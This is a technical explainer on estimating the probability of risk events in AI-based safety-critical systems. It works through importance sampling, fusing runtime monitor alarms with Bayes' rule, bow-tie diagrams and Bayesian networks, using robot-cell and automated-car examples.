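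Adigun and colleagues found the dangerous belt speed of 0.5 metres per second with this kind of search, which looked for the smallest distance between person and robot. An engineer can use the result to limit the belt speed or move the camera. To get a probability from it, the engineer would also need to know how often the belt runs at 0.5 metres per second and in what share of those cases the hand is too close.

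### Can the width of an interval stand in for a probability?

Camilli and colleagues use the rule of thumb that a wider range of dangerous values means a higher likelihood. As their search runs, it builds up a distribution, called the infill sampling criterion, over the feature values that seem most worth simulating next. The analyst takes the interval where this distribution is concentrated, for example "illuminance from 100 to 300 lux", and uses the interval's width as a basis for estimating the probability.

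The rule ignores how often the values occur, which can change the probability substantially. In the worked example, at 0.9 metres, the event is possible at every arm speed and at operator speeds between 1.25 and 2 metres per second, which is 37.5% of the operator's speed range. These intervals stay the same whether the operator's speed is uniformly distributed or usually low, but the probability of the event is 28% in the first case and 8% in the second.

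Even if the speeds are uniformly distributed, using the intervals overestimates the probability, because the dangerous region fills only three quarters of the rectangle formed by the two intervals. For example, when the operator moves at 1.3 metres per second and the arm at 0.5, both speeds are within their intervals, but the operator is still far enough from the arm.

Using the infill criterion for this purpose is also a problem because it is designed to choose the next simulation, so it depends on which simulations have already been run. As the algorithm approaches the worst case, the interval can shrink without the cell becoming any safer. At best, the interval's width can help to rank situations whose feature values are about equally common and whose searches have run for equally long.

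*Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues, 2023) uses the simulations from a search to fit a statistical model that predicts which conditions lead to failure. The model needs much less computation than the simulator, so the failure probability can be estimated by evaluating the model for a very large number of conditions, each weighted by its probability in operation. This keeps the search separate from the distribution f. The accuracy of the estimate is limited by the model's predictions, particularly for failures in regions that the search has hardly visited.

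### Correcting a steered sample

If analysts know how much the search oversampled certain conditions, they can correct for this. Suppose a search runs 100 simulations of the cell, 80 in dim light and 20 in bright light. Violations occur in 50% of the dim runs (40) and 5% of the bright runs (1), so the raw share is 41%. In actual use, however, the light is dim only 5% of the time.

The correction gives each run an *importance weight*, the probability of its conditions in actual use divided by their share in the sample:

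| Light | Actual use | Sample | Weight | Violations | Weighted violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dim | 5% | 80% | 0.0625 | 40 | 2.5 |
| Bright | 95% | 20% | 4.75 | 1 | 4.75 |
| Total | | | | 41 | 7.25 |

Dividing 7.25 by the 100 runs gives about 7%, less than a fifth of the raw share. The same correction works for Adigun and colleagues' decision tree. The analyst multiplies the violation rate at the end of each branch by how often that branch's conditions occur in the factory, then adds the results.

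The corrected figure is right on average but not very precise here. Almost two thirds of it comes from the single violation in bright light. The estimate would have been 2.5% with no violation there and 12% with two. The standard error is about 4.6 percentage points, compared with 2.6 for plain Monte Carlo with 100 runs drawn from the actual mix of conditions. The search estimated the probability less precisely because most of its runs were in dim light, which contributes little to the total.

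Concentrating runs in dim light can reduce the sampling error. If bright light were harmless, the true figure would be 2.5%, and the 80 runs in dim light would estimate it with an error of about 0.3 percentage points, compared with 1.6 points for plain sampling with 100 runs. In *importance sampling*, the analyst uses this effect deliberately by drawing from a distribution q that produces more events than the actual distribution f, and giving each draw x the weight f(x)/q(x).

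The method requires that q be able to produce every kind of failure that can occur, a condition that *Scalable Importance Sampling in High Dimensions with Low-Rank Mixture Proposals* (2025) states formally. Weighting cannot correct for kinds of failure that are missing from the sample. If the search had never tried bright light, the estimate for the cell would have been 2.5% instead of 7%, and the data would have given no sign of the error.

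The weights also have to cover every condition the search steered. Correcting for light alone assumes that the 80 dim runs are typical of dim conditions. If the algorithm also moved the operator's hand closer to the arm, the 50% is also too high, and the weights must use the joint probability of light and hand position. With many search algorithms this is impossible in practice, because each run depends on the results of earlier ones and nobody can say how probable a given run was. Lipkis and Agogino (2023) warn in their NASA slides, *Adversarial RL-Informed Sampling*, that probabilities "may be misleading" if the process that generates failures has been accelerated. A practical solution is to use the search only to find hazards and then run separate simulations for the estimate, sampled from a known q that concentrates on the dangerous conditions but still includes the others.

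### Where the ranges and distributions come from

All of these calculations require f. Often nobody has measured it, so an expert gives a lowest and a highest value for each feature, and the analyst assumes a uniform distribution between them. Separate ranges allow every combination of values, including some that never occur, such as a fast belt during maintenance.

Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, derive the permitted conditions from recordings instead. They want to obtain an *operational design domain*, the set of conditions under which a system is designed to operate. Each recorded state gets a smooth bump that is 1 at the state itself and falls towards 0 with distance. The bumps combine into a score between 0 and 1:

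score = 1 − (1 − bump₁)(1 − bump₂)…

Two bumps of 0.5 at the same point give 0.75. A new condition belongs to the domain if its score exceeds a threshold. The researchers set this threshold using held-out recordings.

The method was tested on two experimental versions of an aircraft collision avoidance system for which the true domain was known. More than 99% of the test points it accepted belonged to the domain. But at the calibrated threshold, it accepted only 59% of the points in the domain for one version and 46% for the other, because the recorded flights did not cover large parts of the domain.

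Another test removed a region from the domain and measured how many points in it each method wrongly accepted. The smallest convex shape around the data, which has no holes or dents, accepted 55%. The paper's method accepted 4%, and about 0.5% once it had examples from the removed region. A list of separate ranges encloses at least as much as the convex shape, so it would presumably do no better.

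This solves the problem of the ranges but not the frequencies. Christensen and colleagues merge repeated recordings of the same state before they build the domain. They keep the counts on file, but a state that occurred 10,000 times affects the domain's shape no more than one that occurred once. That is sensible for deciding where a system may operate, but the probability of a risk event depends on the counts, so an analyst would have to go back to them to estimate f. The score can't replace the counts because it measures closeness to recorded states. Christensen and colleagues also point out that the domain includes any unsafe conditions in the recordings.

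Bajrami and colleagues kept the frequencies. They used a depth camera in two working robot cells to record where people were over several shifts. The operators spent most of their time in a small area in front of the fixture and rarely entered much of the safety zone. The researchers then replayed the recorded paths against several possible sizes of the protective field and counted how often each size would have stopped the robot. This is Monte Carlo simulation with recorded cases in place of random draws. It needs no assumption about independence, because the recording already includes any connection between position, speed and time of day.

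For one cell, they proposed reducing the safety distance from 1.744 to 1.435 metres, and productivity rose by an average of 9% across the two cells. They kept the safety formula unchanged, including its assumed walking speed of 1.6 metres per second, and used the recordings only to choose among the fields it permits. A safety engineer had to approve the result. That caution seems justified, because a few shifts show ordinary movements well but may not include a rare one, such as an operator lunging for a falling part. Operators may also move differently once the field has changed.

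## How is the evidence of separate indicators combined?

The calculations so far use conditions that an analyst knows or assumes in advance. A machine in operation also gets readings from its indicators, and each reading should change the probability of the risk event. Schneider and colleagues describe a criterion that combines the relevant risk factors as one of the unsolved challenges of runtime safety. The arithmetic for combining readings is old and simple, but it depends on an assumption about how the indicators are related.

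### Bayes' rule in odds form

Suppose an automated car passes pedestrians, and call each pass an encounter. In 1% of encounters, the car gets too close. This is the *base rate*, the probability of the risk event before the car has read any indicator. A runtime monitor, software that watches the camera images for signs of trouble, raises an alarm in 50% of the encounters in which the car gets too close and in 5% of the others. (All numbers in this example are invented.)

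Bayes' rule gives the probability of the event E once the alarm A has sounded:

P(E | A) = P(A | E) × P(E) / P(A)

The same rule holds with "no E" in place of E. Dividing one equation by the other cancels P(A), which is convenient because the overall probability of a whole set of readings is hard to estimate. What remains is

P(E | A) / P(no E | A) = P(E) / P(no E) × P(A | E) / P(A | no E)

The *odds* of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen. The base rate of 1% corresponds to odds of 1 to 99. The alarm's factor is the probability that it sounds when the car gets too close, 50%, divided by the probability that it sounds when the car does not, 5%, which gives 10. Statisticians call this factor a likelihood ratio. The alarm raises the odds to 10 to 99, which is a probability of 10/109, or about 9%. The probability is this low because most encounters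 are harmless. In 10,000 encounters, the alarm sounds 50 times when the car gets too close and 495 times when it does not.

With several indicators, the odds form becomes

odds = base-rate odds × factor₁ × factor₂ × …

A second alarm with the same factor raises the odds to 100 to 99, a probability of about 50%. This is correct only if the alarms are independent both among encounters with the risk event and among encounters without it. Methods that simply assume this independence are called *naive Bayes*.

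Silence is evidence too. An alarm stays silent in 50% of the encounters with the risk event and 95% of the others, so its silence has a factor of 0.53. For two alarms that meet the condition, 10,000 encounters look like this:

| Alarms that sound | Risk event | No risk event | Probability of the event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 25 | 25 | 50% |
| Only one | 50 | 940 | 5% |
| Neither | 25 | 8,935 | 0.3% |

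A single alarm now means 5% instead of 9%, because the other alarm has had its chance to sound and has not.

### Two alarms that read the same fog

Suppose one alarm responds to blurred images and the other to images unlike those in the training data. Fog causes both. If the two alarms always sound together, the second adds no information, and the probability stays at 9%. An analyst who multiplies the factors gets 50%. This mistake is called *double counting*. It also underestimates the risk when neither alarm sounds, giving a probability of 0.3% when the true value is 0.5%.

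Most pairs of indicators fall somewhere between full independence and complete overlap. For measurements with normally distributed errors, Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, quote a standard formula. If every two of k measurements have errors with a correlation of ρ, together they are worth

k / [1 + (k − 1)ρ]

independent ones. Two measurements with a correlation of 0.5 are therefore worth 1.33. If they agree and each has a factor of 10, the combined factor is 10 to the power of 1.33, or about 22, and the probability is 18%.

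The formula is only a guide for alarms, because alarms give yes-or-no answers. Shao and colleagues also calculated exact values for yes-or-no reports that are each correct 65% of the time. Three agreeing reports from one source count as 3.0 independent reports if their errors are independent and 1.0 if they are copies of each other. They count as 1.7 at a correlation of 0.3 and 1.3 at 0.6, slightly less than the formula's 1.9 and 1.4.

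One way to avoid double counting is to count each source only once, much as RiskML keeps only the largest score. This discards evidence unless the reports are copies. Shao and colleagues instructed language models to do this when estimating probabilities from such reports. When the errors were independent, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol followed the instruction in all 744 cases, and their estimates were further from the correct probabilities than their estimates without it.

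It is better to measure how much the indicators overlap. *ReAP* (Liu, Qing and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor for robot arms with two alarms. One scores the current camera image for signs of failure. The other predicts how the scene will look after the planned movement, then scores that prediction with the same final layer of the neural network. In simulated tests with the robot control model OpenVLA, the alarms had factors of 4.5 and 3.2 on their own. Multiplying these gives 14, but the measured factor when both alarms sounded was only 6.8. At a base rate of 1%, the probability of failure would be 13% using the multiplied factor and 6% using the measured one.

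A common way to look for overlap is to compare how often two indicators respond together with how often they would by chance. *Organising Trajectory Evidence for Language-Model Agent Assurance* (2026) does this for several checks on AI agents' work. One monitor was trained on the final test's results, and the monitor and the test flagged 161 runs in common, compared with 93 expected by chance.

For the odds form, however, this comparison can mislead. In the table above, each alarm sounds in 545 of the 10,000 encounters, so by chance alone both would sound in about 30. Both sound in 50, even though they fully meet the condition, because both respond to the risk event. The analyst therefore has to count the encounters with the event separately from those without it. Each alarm sounds in half of the 100 encounters with the event, and both sound in a quarter of them, as independence predicts.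 The counts for the other 9,900 encounters also match independence. This check requires a record of enough risk events, which are rare.

### Bow-tie diagrams

Many machines have safeguards that can prevent harm even after something starts to go wrong. Safety engineers draw these safeguards in a *bow-tie diagram*, with the risk event as the knot in the middle. The threats that can cause the event are on the left, and the harm that can follow is on the right. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) describes the diagram as combining a fault tree, which traces an event back to its causes, with an event tree, which traces its consequences.

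Barriers stand along the paths. A preventive barrier can stop a threat from causing the risk event, and a barrier on the right can stop the risk event from doing harm. *Assessing Cyber Risks in Hydropower Systems Through HAZOP and Bow-Tie Analysis* (2026) adds *escalation factors*, conditions that weaken or defeat a barrier. For example, heavy rain can weaken an emergency brake. Indicators and domain features can enter the diagram at these points because they show which barriers are currently likely to work.

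*ReSonAte* (Hartsell et al., 2021) turns the bow-tie diagram into a calculation that runs during operation. Its main example is a simulated car whose neural network plans the path from camera images. The threats are pedestrians crossing the road and vehicles in the car's path, and the network is the preventive barrier against both. The risk event is approaching an obstruction at an unsafe speed. An automatic emergency brake can still prevent a collision by engaging when the distance measured by radar is shorter than the car's stopping distance.

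The calculation multiplies the rate of each threat by the probability that the barrier fails:

rate of unsafe approach = rate of pedestrians × P(network fails for pedestrians) + rate of vehicles × P(network fails for vehicles)

rate of collision = rate of unsafe approach × P(brake fails)

Every term depends on the current state, meaning the weather, any faults in the car and the output of the monitors. The emergency brake works with a probability of 0.833 in little or no rain, 0.056 in the heaviest rain and 0 when the radar has failed. If pedestrians cross 0.5 times a minute, vehicles get in the way once a minute, and the network copes with 40% of both, the car makes 0.9 unsafe approaches a minute. The result is 0.15 collisions a minute in little or no rain and 0.85 in the heaviest rain. Converting these rates to probabilities gives a 14% and a 57% chance of a collision within a minute.

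The multiplication assumes that barriers fail independently once the state is known. Hartsell and colleagues say so openly, and they exclude barriers with shared failure modes. (The risk analysis of an approved automated car has to deal with redundant sensors that fail together.)

The published equations can also give a wrong result when the state is not known, for instance at design time. They average the rate of unsafe approaches and the brake's failure probability separately over all states, then multiply the two averages. Suppose it rains 20% of the time and there is one threat a minute. The network fails in 50% of cases in rain and 10% in dry weather, and the brake fails in 90% of cases in rain and 20% in dry weather. Multiplying the averages gives 0.18 × 0.34, or 0.06 collisions a minute. Multiplying within each state first and then averaging, as with the two cameras in the robot cell,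 gives the correct result of 0.11. This error does not occur at runtime if the state is known.

### How often does a barrier work?

Hartsell and colleagues estimated a barrier's success probability by simulating one threat at a time, so that every unsafe approach was a failure of the barrier under study. They used 300 simulations to fit one barrier.

For each discrete condition, such as "the centre camera is blurred", they applied *Laplace's rule*:

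P(barrier works) = 1 − (failures + 1) / (trials + 2)

Laplace's rule adds one imaginary failure and one imaginary success to the data. A barrier with no failures in 10 trials then has an estimated success probability of 92% instead of 100%. In a bow-tie diagram, a success probability of 100% would set the rate of collisions through that barrier to zero. For no failures in 1,000 trials, Laplace's rule gives a failure probability of 0.1%, twice the figure from the NASA correction.

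When there are few real trials, the imaginary ones can dominate the result. The emergency brake's success probability is 0.042 in the second-heaviest band of rain and 0.056 in the heaviest. The rule gives 0.042 for no successes in 22 trials and 0.056 for none in 16. Quite possibly the brake never worked in either band, and the probability is higher in the heaviest rain only because there were fewer trials.

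One of the monitors gives a continuous score. It is a neural network that learned to reconstruct 6,000 images from simulated drives in clear and rainy weather. It reconstructs unfamiliar images badly, and the score is based on the size of the errors. Hartsell and colleagues turned this score x into a success probability with a *sigmoid*, an S-shaped curve:

P(barrier works | x) = 1 / (1 + exp(a + c × x))

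They chose the curve that makes the simulated successes and failures most probable. The sigmoid suits the odds form because each additional point of x multiplies the odds of success by the same factor. If each point halves the odds, for instance, a success probability of 90% falls to 82% after one point and 69% after two.

The car has three cameras, and each can be blurred or blocked. These six yes-or-no conditions alone have 64 combinations, so 300 simulations would give an average of fewer than five per combination. Hartsell and colleagues therefore estimated the effect of each condition separately, and then needed a formula to combine the estimates.

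### Checking the fusion formula

For conditions numbered s₀ to sₘ, with b for "the barrier works", the published formula is

P(b | s₀, …, sₘ) = [P(b | s₀)P(s₀) × … × P(b | sₘ)P(sₘ)] / [P(b)^(m−1) × P(s₀, …, sₘ)]

It is naive Bayes in another form, and the derivation takes two steps. If the conditions are independent given that the barrier works, Bayes' rule gives

P(b | s₀, …, sₘ) = P(b) × P(s₀ | b) × … × P(sₘ | b) / P(s₀, …, sₘ)

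Each P(sⱼ | b) equals P(b | sⱼ)P(sⱼ)/P(b). There are m + 1 such terms, so the denominator contains P(b)^(m + 1), and the single P(b) in front cancels one factor. The exponent should therefore be m, but the paper has m − 1.

The case of a single condition confirms this. With m = 0, the formula should return P(b | s₀). As printed, it returns P(b | s₀) × P(b), so a success rate of 0.95 would become 0.855 if the overall rate were 0.90. The printed exponent would be right if the conditions were numbered from 1, so this looks like a numbering slip.

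A shortcut in the same paper causes more trouble. If the conditions are also independent of each other overall, their probabilities cancel and the corrected formula shrinks to

P(b | s₀, …, sₘ) = P(b | s₀) × … × P(b | sₘ) / P(b)^m

Hartsell and colleagues made this additional assumption in all their examples, but it can produce impossible probabilities. If a barrier works in 90% of all cases, in 95% when the road is dry and in 97% when traffic is light, the assumption gives a probability of 0.95 × 0.97 / 0.90 = 1.02 that it works when both conditions hold. The resulting collision rate would be negative.

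The odds form cannot produce such a result. The overall odds are 9 to 1. One condition alone raises them to 19 to 1, and the other alone raises them to about 32 to 1. Together they give 19 × 32.3 / 9, or about 68 to 1, a probability of 0.986. The odds form requires the conditions to be independent given failure as well as given success.

The shortcut fails because its assumptions are hard to satisfy together. The two alarms from the first example are independent given the risk event and given its absence, which makes them dependent overall. They sound together 50 times, instead of the 30 expected if they were independent overall. For these alarms, the shortcut would put the probability of the risk event at 84% instead of 50%.

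An analyst who gets a result above 1 at least knows that something is wrong. With success rates of 0.94 and 0.95 instead of 0.95 and 0.97, the shortcut gives 0.992, which looks plausible, but the odds form gives 0.971. The shortcut would therefore put the failure probability at 0.8% instead of 2.9%, underestimating the rate of risk events almost fourfold.

In the simulated car, the shortcut's error was probably small. The network's success rate is 0.351 when the centre camera is blurred and 0.270 when the right one is. It is 0.395 with one camera blocked and 0.404 without that fault, so the overall rate must be about 0.40. When both the centre and right cameras are blurred, the shortcut gives 0.237 and the odds form gives 0.231. The difference between the two methods matters for a barrier fit for real traffic, which would need a much higher success rate.

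Neither version prevents double counting. Fog can blur an image and also make it unfamiliar, so a blur detector and the reconstruction monitor may both respond to the same fog.

### Comparing the predictions with outcomes

Hartsell and colleagues tested the calculation on 608 validation outcomes from the simulated car. They compared it with a fixed collision rate that ignores the current state, using the *log-likelihood*, which is the logarithm of the probability that a model assigned to the observed outcomes.

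Suppose a car makes four drives, one of them in rain, and has a collision only on the rainy one. A model that predicts a 25% chance of a collision on every drive gives these four outcomes a probability of 0.25 × 0.75³, about 0.11. A model that predicts 70% in rain and 10% otherwise gives them 0.70 × 0.90³, about 0.51. The natural logarithms are −2.25 and −0.67, and the better model has the value closer to zero. Logarithms are practical because the product over hundreds of outcomes is extremely small, while the sum of the logarithms is easy to handle. A model that predicts 0% for something that then happens gets minus infinity, which is another reason to use Laplace's rule.

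ReSonAte's log-likelihood was −709.8, and the fixed rate's was −740.7. The difference, 30.9, is the logarithm of the likelihood ratio, although the paper calls it a ratio. If the logarithms are natural, the observed outcomes were exp(30.9), or about 26 trillion, times as probable under ReSonAte's state-dependent rates as under the fixed rate.

This number is so large that the state of the car almost certainly helps to predict collisions, but spread over 608 outcomes, it is a modest average gain of about 5% per outcome. The calculation also treats the outcomes as independent, so it counts some of the evidence more than once if several outcomes came from the same drive.

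A fixed rate is a weak baseline, since any model that accounts for the danger of rain should beat it. The comparison also does not show whether the predicted rates match observed frequencies, a property called *calibration*. ReSonAte overestimated collision rates above one per minute. This errs on the safe side and hardly affects the decision, because a car in that state should stop anyway.

Each calculation took about 0.3 milliseconds, fast enough to repeat for every camera image. Hartsell and colleagues also applied the method to a simulated underwater vehicle that inspects a pipeline and uses sonar to avoid obstacles. The vehicle can surface if the risk exceeds a limit, just as the car can stop. The researchers describe the underwater results as preliminary, so most of the evidence comes from one simulated car that collided often.

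### Getting enough data on failures

*Risk-Aware Scene Sampling for Dynamic Assurance of Autonomous Systems* (Ramakrishna, Luo and colleagues, 2022), by part of the same team, presents two methods of searching for dangerous scenes for mature products, in which collisions are much rarer. With these methods, 83% and 92% of the simulated scenes were high-risk, compared with 66% for random search and 56% and 71% for two systematic ways of covering the range of conditions.

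The search follows a score that adds ReSonAte's own risk estimate to the car's traffic violations, which in the example are running a stop sign, running a red light and leaving the route. If ReSonAte underestimates the danger of some condition, the score will steer the search away from scenes that could reveal the error, unless the car also commits one of these violations.

A steered sample can also distort the estimates for single conditions. If the search concentrates on heavy rain, most scenes with a blurred camera will also be rainy, so the success rate for "blurred camera" will be too low. When the formula combines this rate with the success rate for "heavy rain", it counts the effect of rain twice.

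Operation also provides data. In *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance*, Denney and Pai (2024) update a bow-tie diagram between missions for a self-taxiing aircraft, which uses a neural network to estimate its position from camera images. One threat is that the runway markings are hard to see, and one barrier against it is switching the network off in time. In the paper's invented figures, this barrier worked in 24 of 32 test runs (75%).

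The update adds the new counts to the old ones. After 10 taxi operations with 4 failures, the barrier has worked in 30 of 42 cases, or 71%. The probability of obscured markings rises from 10 in 200 to 14 in 210, or 6.7%. As a result, the probability of running off the side of the runway, calculated from the bow-tie diagram, rises from 1.6 to 2.4 in 100,000. This is an increase by a factor of 1.49, but the official risk category stays at "low". Denney and Pai want to detect this kind of gradual change before an accident reveals it.

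The example also counts the six operations without a failure twice, once as successes of the barrier and once as operations with visible markings. If the markings were visible in those six, the barrier wasn't needed and can't have succeeded, so it failed in all four cases where it was needed. If the markings were obscured in all ten operations, the threat is much more common than 6.7%. The published update raises the risk from this threat by a factor of 1.5, but the two consistent readings give factors of 1.8 and 2.2. To avoid the double count, the software has to record when a threat occurs as well as when a barrier fails.

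### One estimate for each combination

An engineer with enough data does not need a fusion formula. *CUBICS* (Herd, Kelly and Trapp, 2026) divides the operational design domain into combinations of conditions, such as "foggy, at dawn or dusk", and counts successes and failures in each one. The estimate for this combination comes from cases in which both conditions were present, so it requires no assumption about how fog and poor light jointly affect the component.

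Herd and colleagues tested this on an object detector for street scenes. It found 65% of 24,650 people overall and about the same share in clear daylight, but just 5 of the 22 who appeared in fog at dawn or dusk. Laplace's rule turns this into a detection probability of 25%. With only 22 cases, the true value could be quite different, and the method reports that uncertainty along with the estimate. The detector also missed the one truck that appeared on a foggy night. Laplace's rule gives a detection probability of one third here, but a single case provides almost no information about the detector.

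So the method needs data instead of an assumption about independence, and every additional condition at least doubles the number of combinations. In its general form, the method also still assumes that the conditions are independent of each other, because it weights each combination by multiplying the probabilities of the separate conditions. Fog is more common at dawn than at noon, so foggy dawns get too little weight, an error like the one with arm speed and light in the robot cell. Recording how often each combination occurs would solve this.

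*A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (2026) uses indicators to raise or lower the confidence in individual safety claims during operation, and presents this as a complement to methods that update the probability of an accident. *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance, 2025) starts from a hazard analysis and a fault tree, just as ReSonAte starts from a bow-tie diagram. For an automated valet parking system, it combines the environmental conditions and the object detector's uncertainty in a single Bayesian network, in which one condition can influence another.

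## How does a Bayesian network handle inputs that influence each other?

In a Bayesian network, the analyst draws arrows to each variable from its direct causes, then gives the variable's probabilities for each combination of those causes. This is a compromise between naive Bayes, which gives inaccurate probabilities when indicators share a cause, and counting every combination of conditions, which takes more data than most engineers have. Leaving out an arrow reduces the number of probabilities needed, but it also means assuming that one variable doesn't directly influence the other.

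### A network for the robot cell

Suppose the robot cell has a detector that looks for the operator's hand and a monitor that raises an alarm when the detector seems unreliable. If the detector misses the hand, the arm doesn't slow down, and if the arm is also moving fast, the distance becomes too small. In dim light the detector misses more hands and the monitor raises more false alarms. The network has five variables (all numbers are invented):

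| Variable | Direct causes | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Light is dim | none | 20% |
| Arm is fast | none | 30% |
| Detector misses the hand | light | 30% if dim, 5% if bright |
| Monitor raises an alarm | light, detector | see the next table |
| Distance becomes too small | detector, speed | 100% if the detector misses the hand and the arm is fast, otherwise 0% |

The alarm has two causes, so its table has four entries:

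| Light | Alarm if the detector misses the hand | Alarm if it finds the hand |
|---|---|---|
| Dim | 80% | 60% |
| Bright | 80% | 5% |

The probability of a complete state of the cell is the product of one entry per variable:

P(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(x₁ | causes of x₁) × … × P(xₙ | causes of xₙ)

For example, the probability of dim light, a fast arm, a missed hand, an alarm and too small a distance is 20% × 30% × 30% × 80% × 100%, or 1.4%. Any other probability is a sum of such products. Five yes-or-no variables have 32 possible states, so a table of their probabilities would need 31 numbers. The network needs 12, and four of those are the zeros and ones for the risk event.

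The detector has the same miss rates as the two cameras in the earlier example, so it misses 10% of hands overall. In the network, speed is independent of whether the detector misses a hand, so the probability of the risk event is 10% × 30%, or 3% per encounter.

### What an alarm means in the dark

In 10,000 encounters, the tables lead to these numbers:

| Light | Detector | Encounters | With an alarm |
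|---|---|---|---|
| Dim | misses the hand | 600 | 480 |
| Dim | finds the hand | 1,400 | 840 |
| Bright | misses the hand | 400 | 320 |
| Bright | finds the hand | 7,600 | 380 |
| All | | 10,000 | 2,020 |

The detector missed the hand in 800 of the 2,020 encounters with an alarm. An alarm therefore raises the probability of a miss from 10% to 40%, and the probability of the risk event from 3% to 12%.

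If somebody then notices that the lights are off, the probability of a miss falls slightly, to 480 out of 1,320, or 36%, and that of the risk event falls to 11%. Both fall even though the detector misses six times as many hands in dim light. Darkness also makes a false alarm much more likely, so the alarm is weaker evidence that the detector has failed. Statisticians call this *explaining away*.

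| Light | Risk event without knowing about the alarm | Risk event after an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown | 3% | 12% |
| Dim | 9% | 11% |
| Bright | 1.5% | 14% |

In bright light, the alarm multiplies the odds of a miss by 80/5, or 16. In dim light, it multiplies them by only 80/60, or about 1.3. An engineer could conclude that the arm should stop immediately if the alarm sounds in bright light, and should run slowly in dim light whether or not the alarm sounds.

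Naive Bayes would treat "alarm" and "dim" as separate pieces of evidence, multiply their factors of 5.9 and 3.9, and give a 72% probability of a miss, twice the correct figure.

A network can also carry information from one encounter to the next. After an alarm, the probability that the hall is dim is 65% instead of 20%, because 1,320 of the 2,020 alarms come from dim encounters. If the light stays the same, the probability that the detector will miss the hand in the next encounter is 21%, before the monitor gives a new reading. Fenton and Neil (2007) illustrate such a *dynamic Bayesian network* in *Managing Risk in the Modern World* with a river, where the water level at the end of one interval is the starting level for the next.

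### Explaining away depends on the tables

The standard teaching example concerns two colleagues, Martin and Norman. A train strike can make both of them late, and Martin may also oversleep. In Fenton and Neil's version, the probability of a strike is 10% and that of Martin oversleeping is 40%. If Martin is late, these rise to 15% and 56%. If Norman is late too, the probability of a strike rises to 59% and that of oversleeping falls to 51%, because Norman's lateness is evidence of a strike, which would also explain Martin's lateness.

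An earlier version of the example appears in SERENE Partners' *The SERENE Method Manual* (1999), the handbook of an EU-funded project on the safety of programmable electronics. In this version, learning that Norman is late raises the probability that Martin overslept from 41% to 44%, even though the manual also presents the example as explaining away. According to the manual's table, oversleeping affects whether Martin is late only during a strike. On an ordinary day, he is late half the time whether or not he oversleeps. Norman's lateness is evidence of a strike, so it makes it more likely that Martin overslept. Finding one cause of an alarm can therefore make another more likely if the causes reinforce each other, so an analyst can't assume that it makes the others less likely.

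SERENE Partners also describe when information about one variable changes the probability of another. In a chain, such as light → detector → risk event, the light gives information about the event until somebody knows whether the detector missed the hand. After that, it adds nothing. The same holds for two effects of a common cause, such as misses by two cameras in the same light. With a common effect, it is the other way round. Arm speed and detector failure are independent in the cell until somebody observes the outcome. If the arm was fast and the distance stayed large enough, the detector must have found the hand. (The manual's formal definition has "diverging" in the clause about common effects, where it should have "converging".)

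### The cost of large tables

A variable with n yes-or-no causes needs a table with 2ⁿ rows. Two causes take four rows, ten take 1,024, and twenty take more than a million. The table grows even faster when the variables have more than two levels. If a variable and its two causes each have five levels, from very low to very high, the table has 125 entries. Fenton and Neil write from experience that experts filling in such a table contradict themselves in many ways, and that the task becomes infeasible with seven levels or with more than two causes.

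Computation can also be a problem. SERENE Partners note that no algorithm is efficient for every network. But since the late 1980s, programs have been able to group the variables into clusters and pass probabilities between them, which works well as long as the clusters stay small. According to Fenton and Neil, they usually do, even in networks with hundreds of variables, so most safety analysts will find it harder to fill in the tables.

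The *noisy-OR* rule replaces the large table with one number per cause. Suppose a dirty lens makes the detector miss a hand with a probability of 5%, glare does so with 10%, and a sleeve the same colour as the belt with 8%. A *leak* of 1% covers everything not on the list. If each cause acts independently, the detector finds the hand only when none of them makes it fail:

P(miss) = 1 − (1 − leak) × (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ)

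The product includes only the causes that are present. With all three, the probability is 1 − 0.99 × 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.92, or 22%. Adding the four probabilities (1%, 5%, 10% and 8%) would give 24%, and with more or stronger causes the sum could exceed 100%. Ten causes need 11 numbers instead of 1,024.

The probability entered for each cause must exclude the leak. If an engineer measures a miss rate of 5% in encounters where the lens was dirty and nothing else was wrong, that 5% already includes the leak. Using three rates measured this way in the formula counts the leak four times, once in each rate and once as its own term. Removing the leak from the three rates lowers the result for all three causes together from 22% to 20%.

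Noisy-OR underestimates the risk when conditions reinforce each other. Dirt on a lens scatters glare across the whole image, so the two together may be far worse than either alone. Noisy-OR gives 15% for a dirty lens with glare, which is less than half the true figure if that figure is 40%. The rule overestimates the risk when several conditions affect the same cases. For example, if glare and a dirty lens hide exactly the same hands, the rule counts the second condition as extra risk even though it adds none.

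Noisy-OR would not work for the risk event itself. The arm does harm only when it is fast and the detector misses a hand, so either cause alone gives the event a probability of zero. Noisy-OR would also give zero for both together, but the correct value is 100%. It is sensible to keep a full table for the few causes that interact and use noisy-OR for the rest.

### From a fault tree to a network

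Many safety teams already have a fault tree, which breaks a risk event down into its causes with AND and OR gates. It takes little work to turn one into a network. Each event becomes a variable, each connection becomes an arrow from cause to effect, and each gate becomes a table of zeros and ones. The table for an AND gate has a 1 only in the row where all inputs are true, and the table for an OR gate has a 0 only in the row where all inputs are false. In the robot cell, "distance becomes too small" is an AND gate with the inputs "detector misses the hand" and "arm is fast".

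At this point the network gives the same results as the tree. It becomes more useful once the analyst adds arrows that a fault tree doesn't have, especially those from common causes. Suppose the evening shift has to catch up, so that the arm is fast in 70% of dim encounters and 20% of bright ones. It is still fast in 30% of encounters overall, and the detector still misses 10% of hands. But both now tend to happen in the dark:

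P(event) = 20% × 30% × 70% + 80% × 5% × 20% = 5%

Multiplying the two overall probabilities at the AND gate gives 3%, which is right only if the inputs are independent. In this example, assuming independence makes the result too low at the AND gate but too high at an OR gate. The probability that the arm is fast or the detector misses the hand is 35%, but the rule for independent inputs gives 37%.

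The new arrow also changes what the observations mean:

| What is known | Risk event, light does not affect speed | Risk event, light affects speed |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3% | 5% |
| Alarm | 12% | 20% |
| Alarm and dim light | 11% | 25% |

Learning that the lights are off slightly lowers the probability of the risk event without the arrow, but raises it once the arrow is added. This is because dim light now also means that the arm is probably fast, even though the alarm is still weaker evidence about the detector in the dark.

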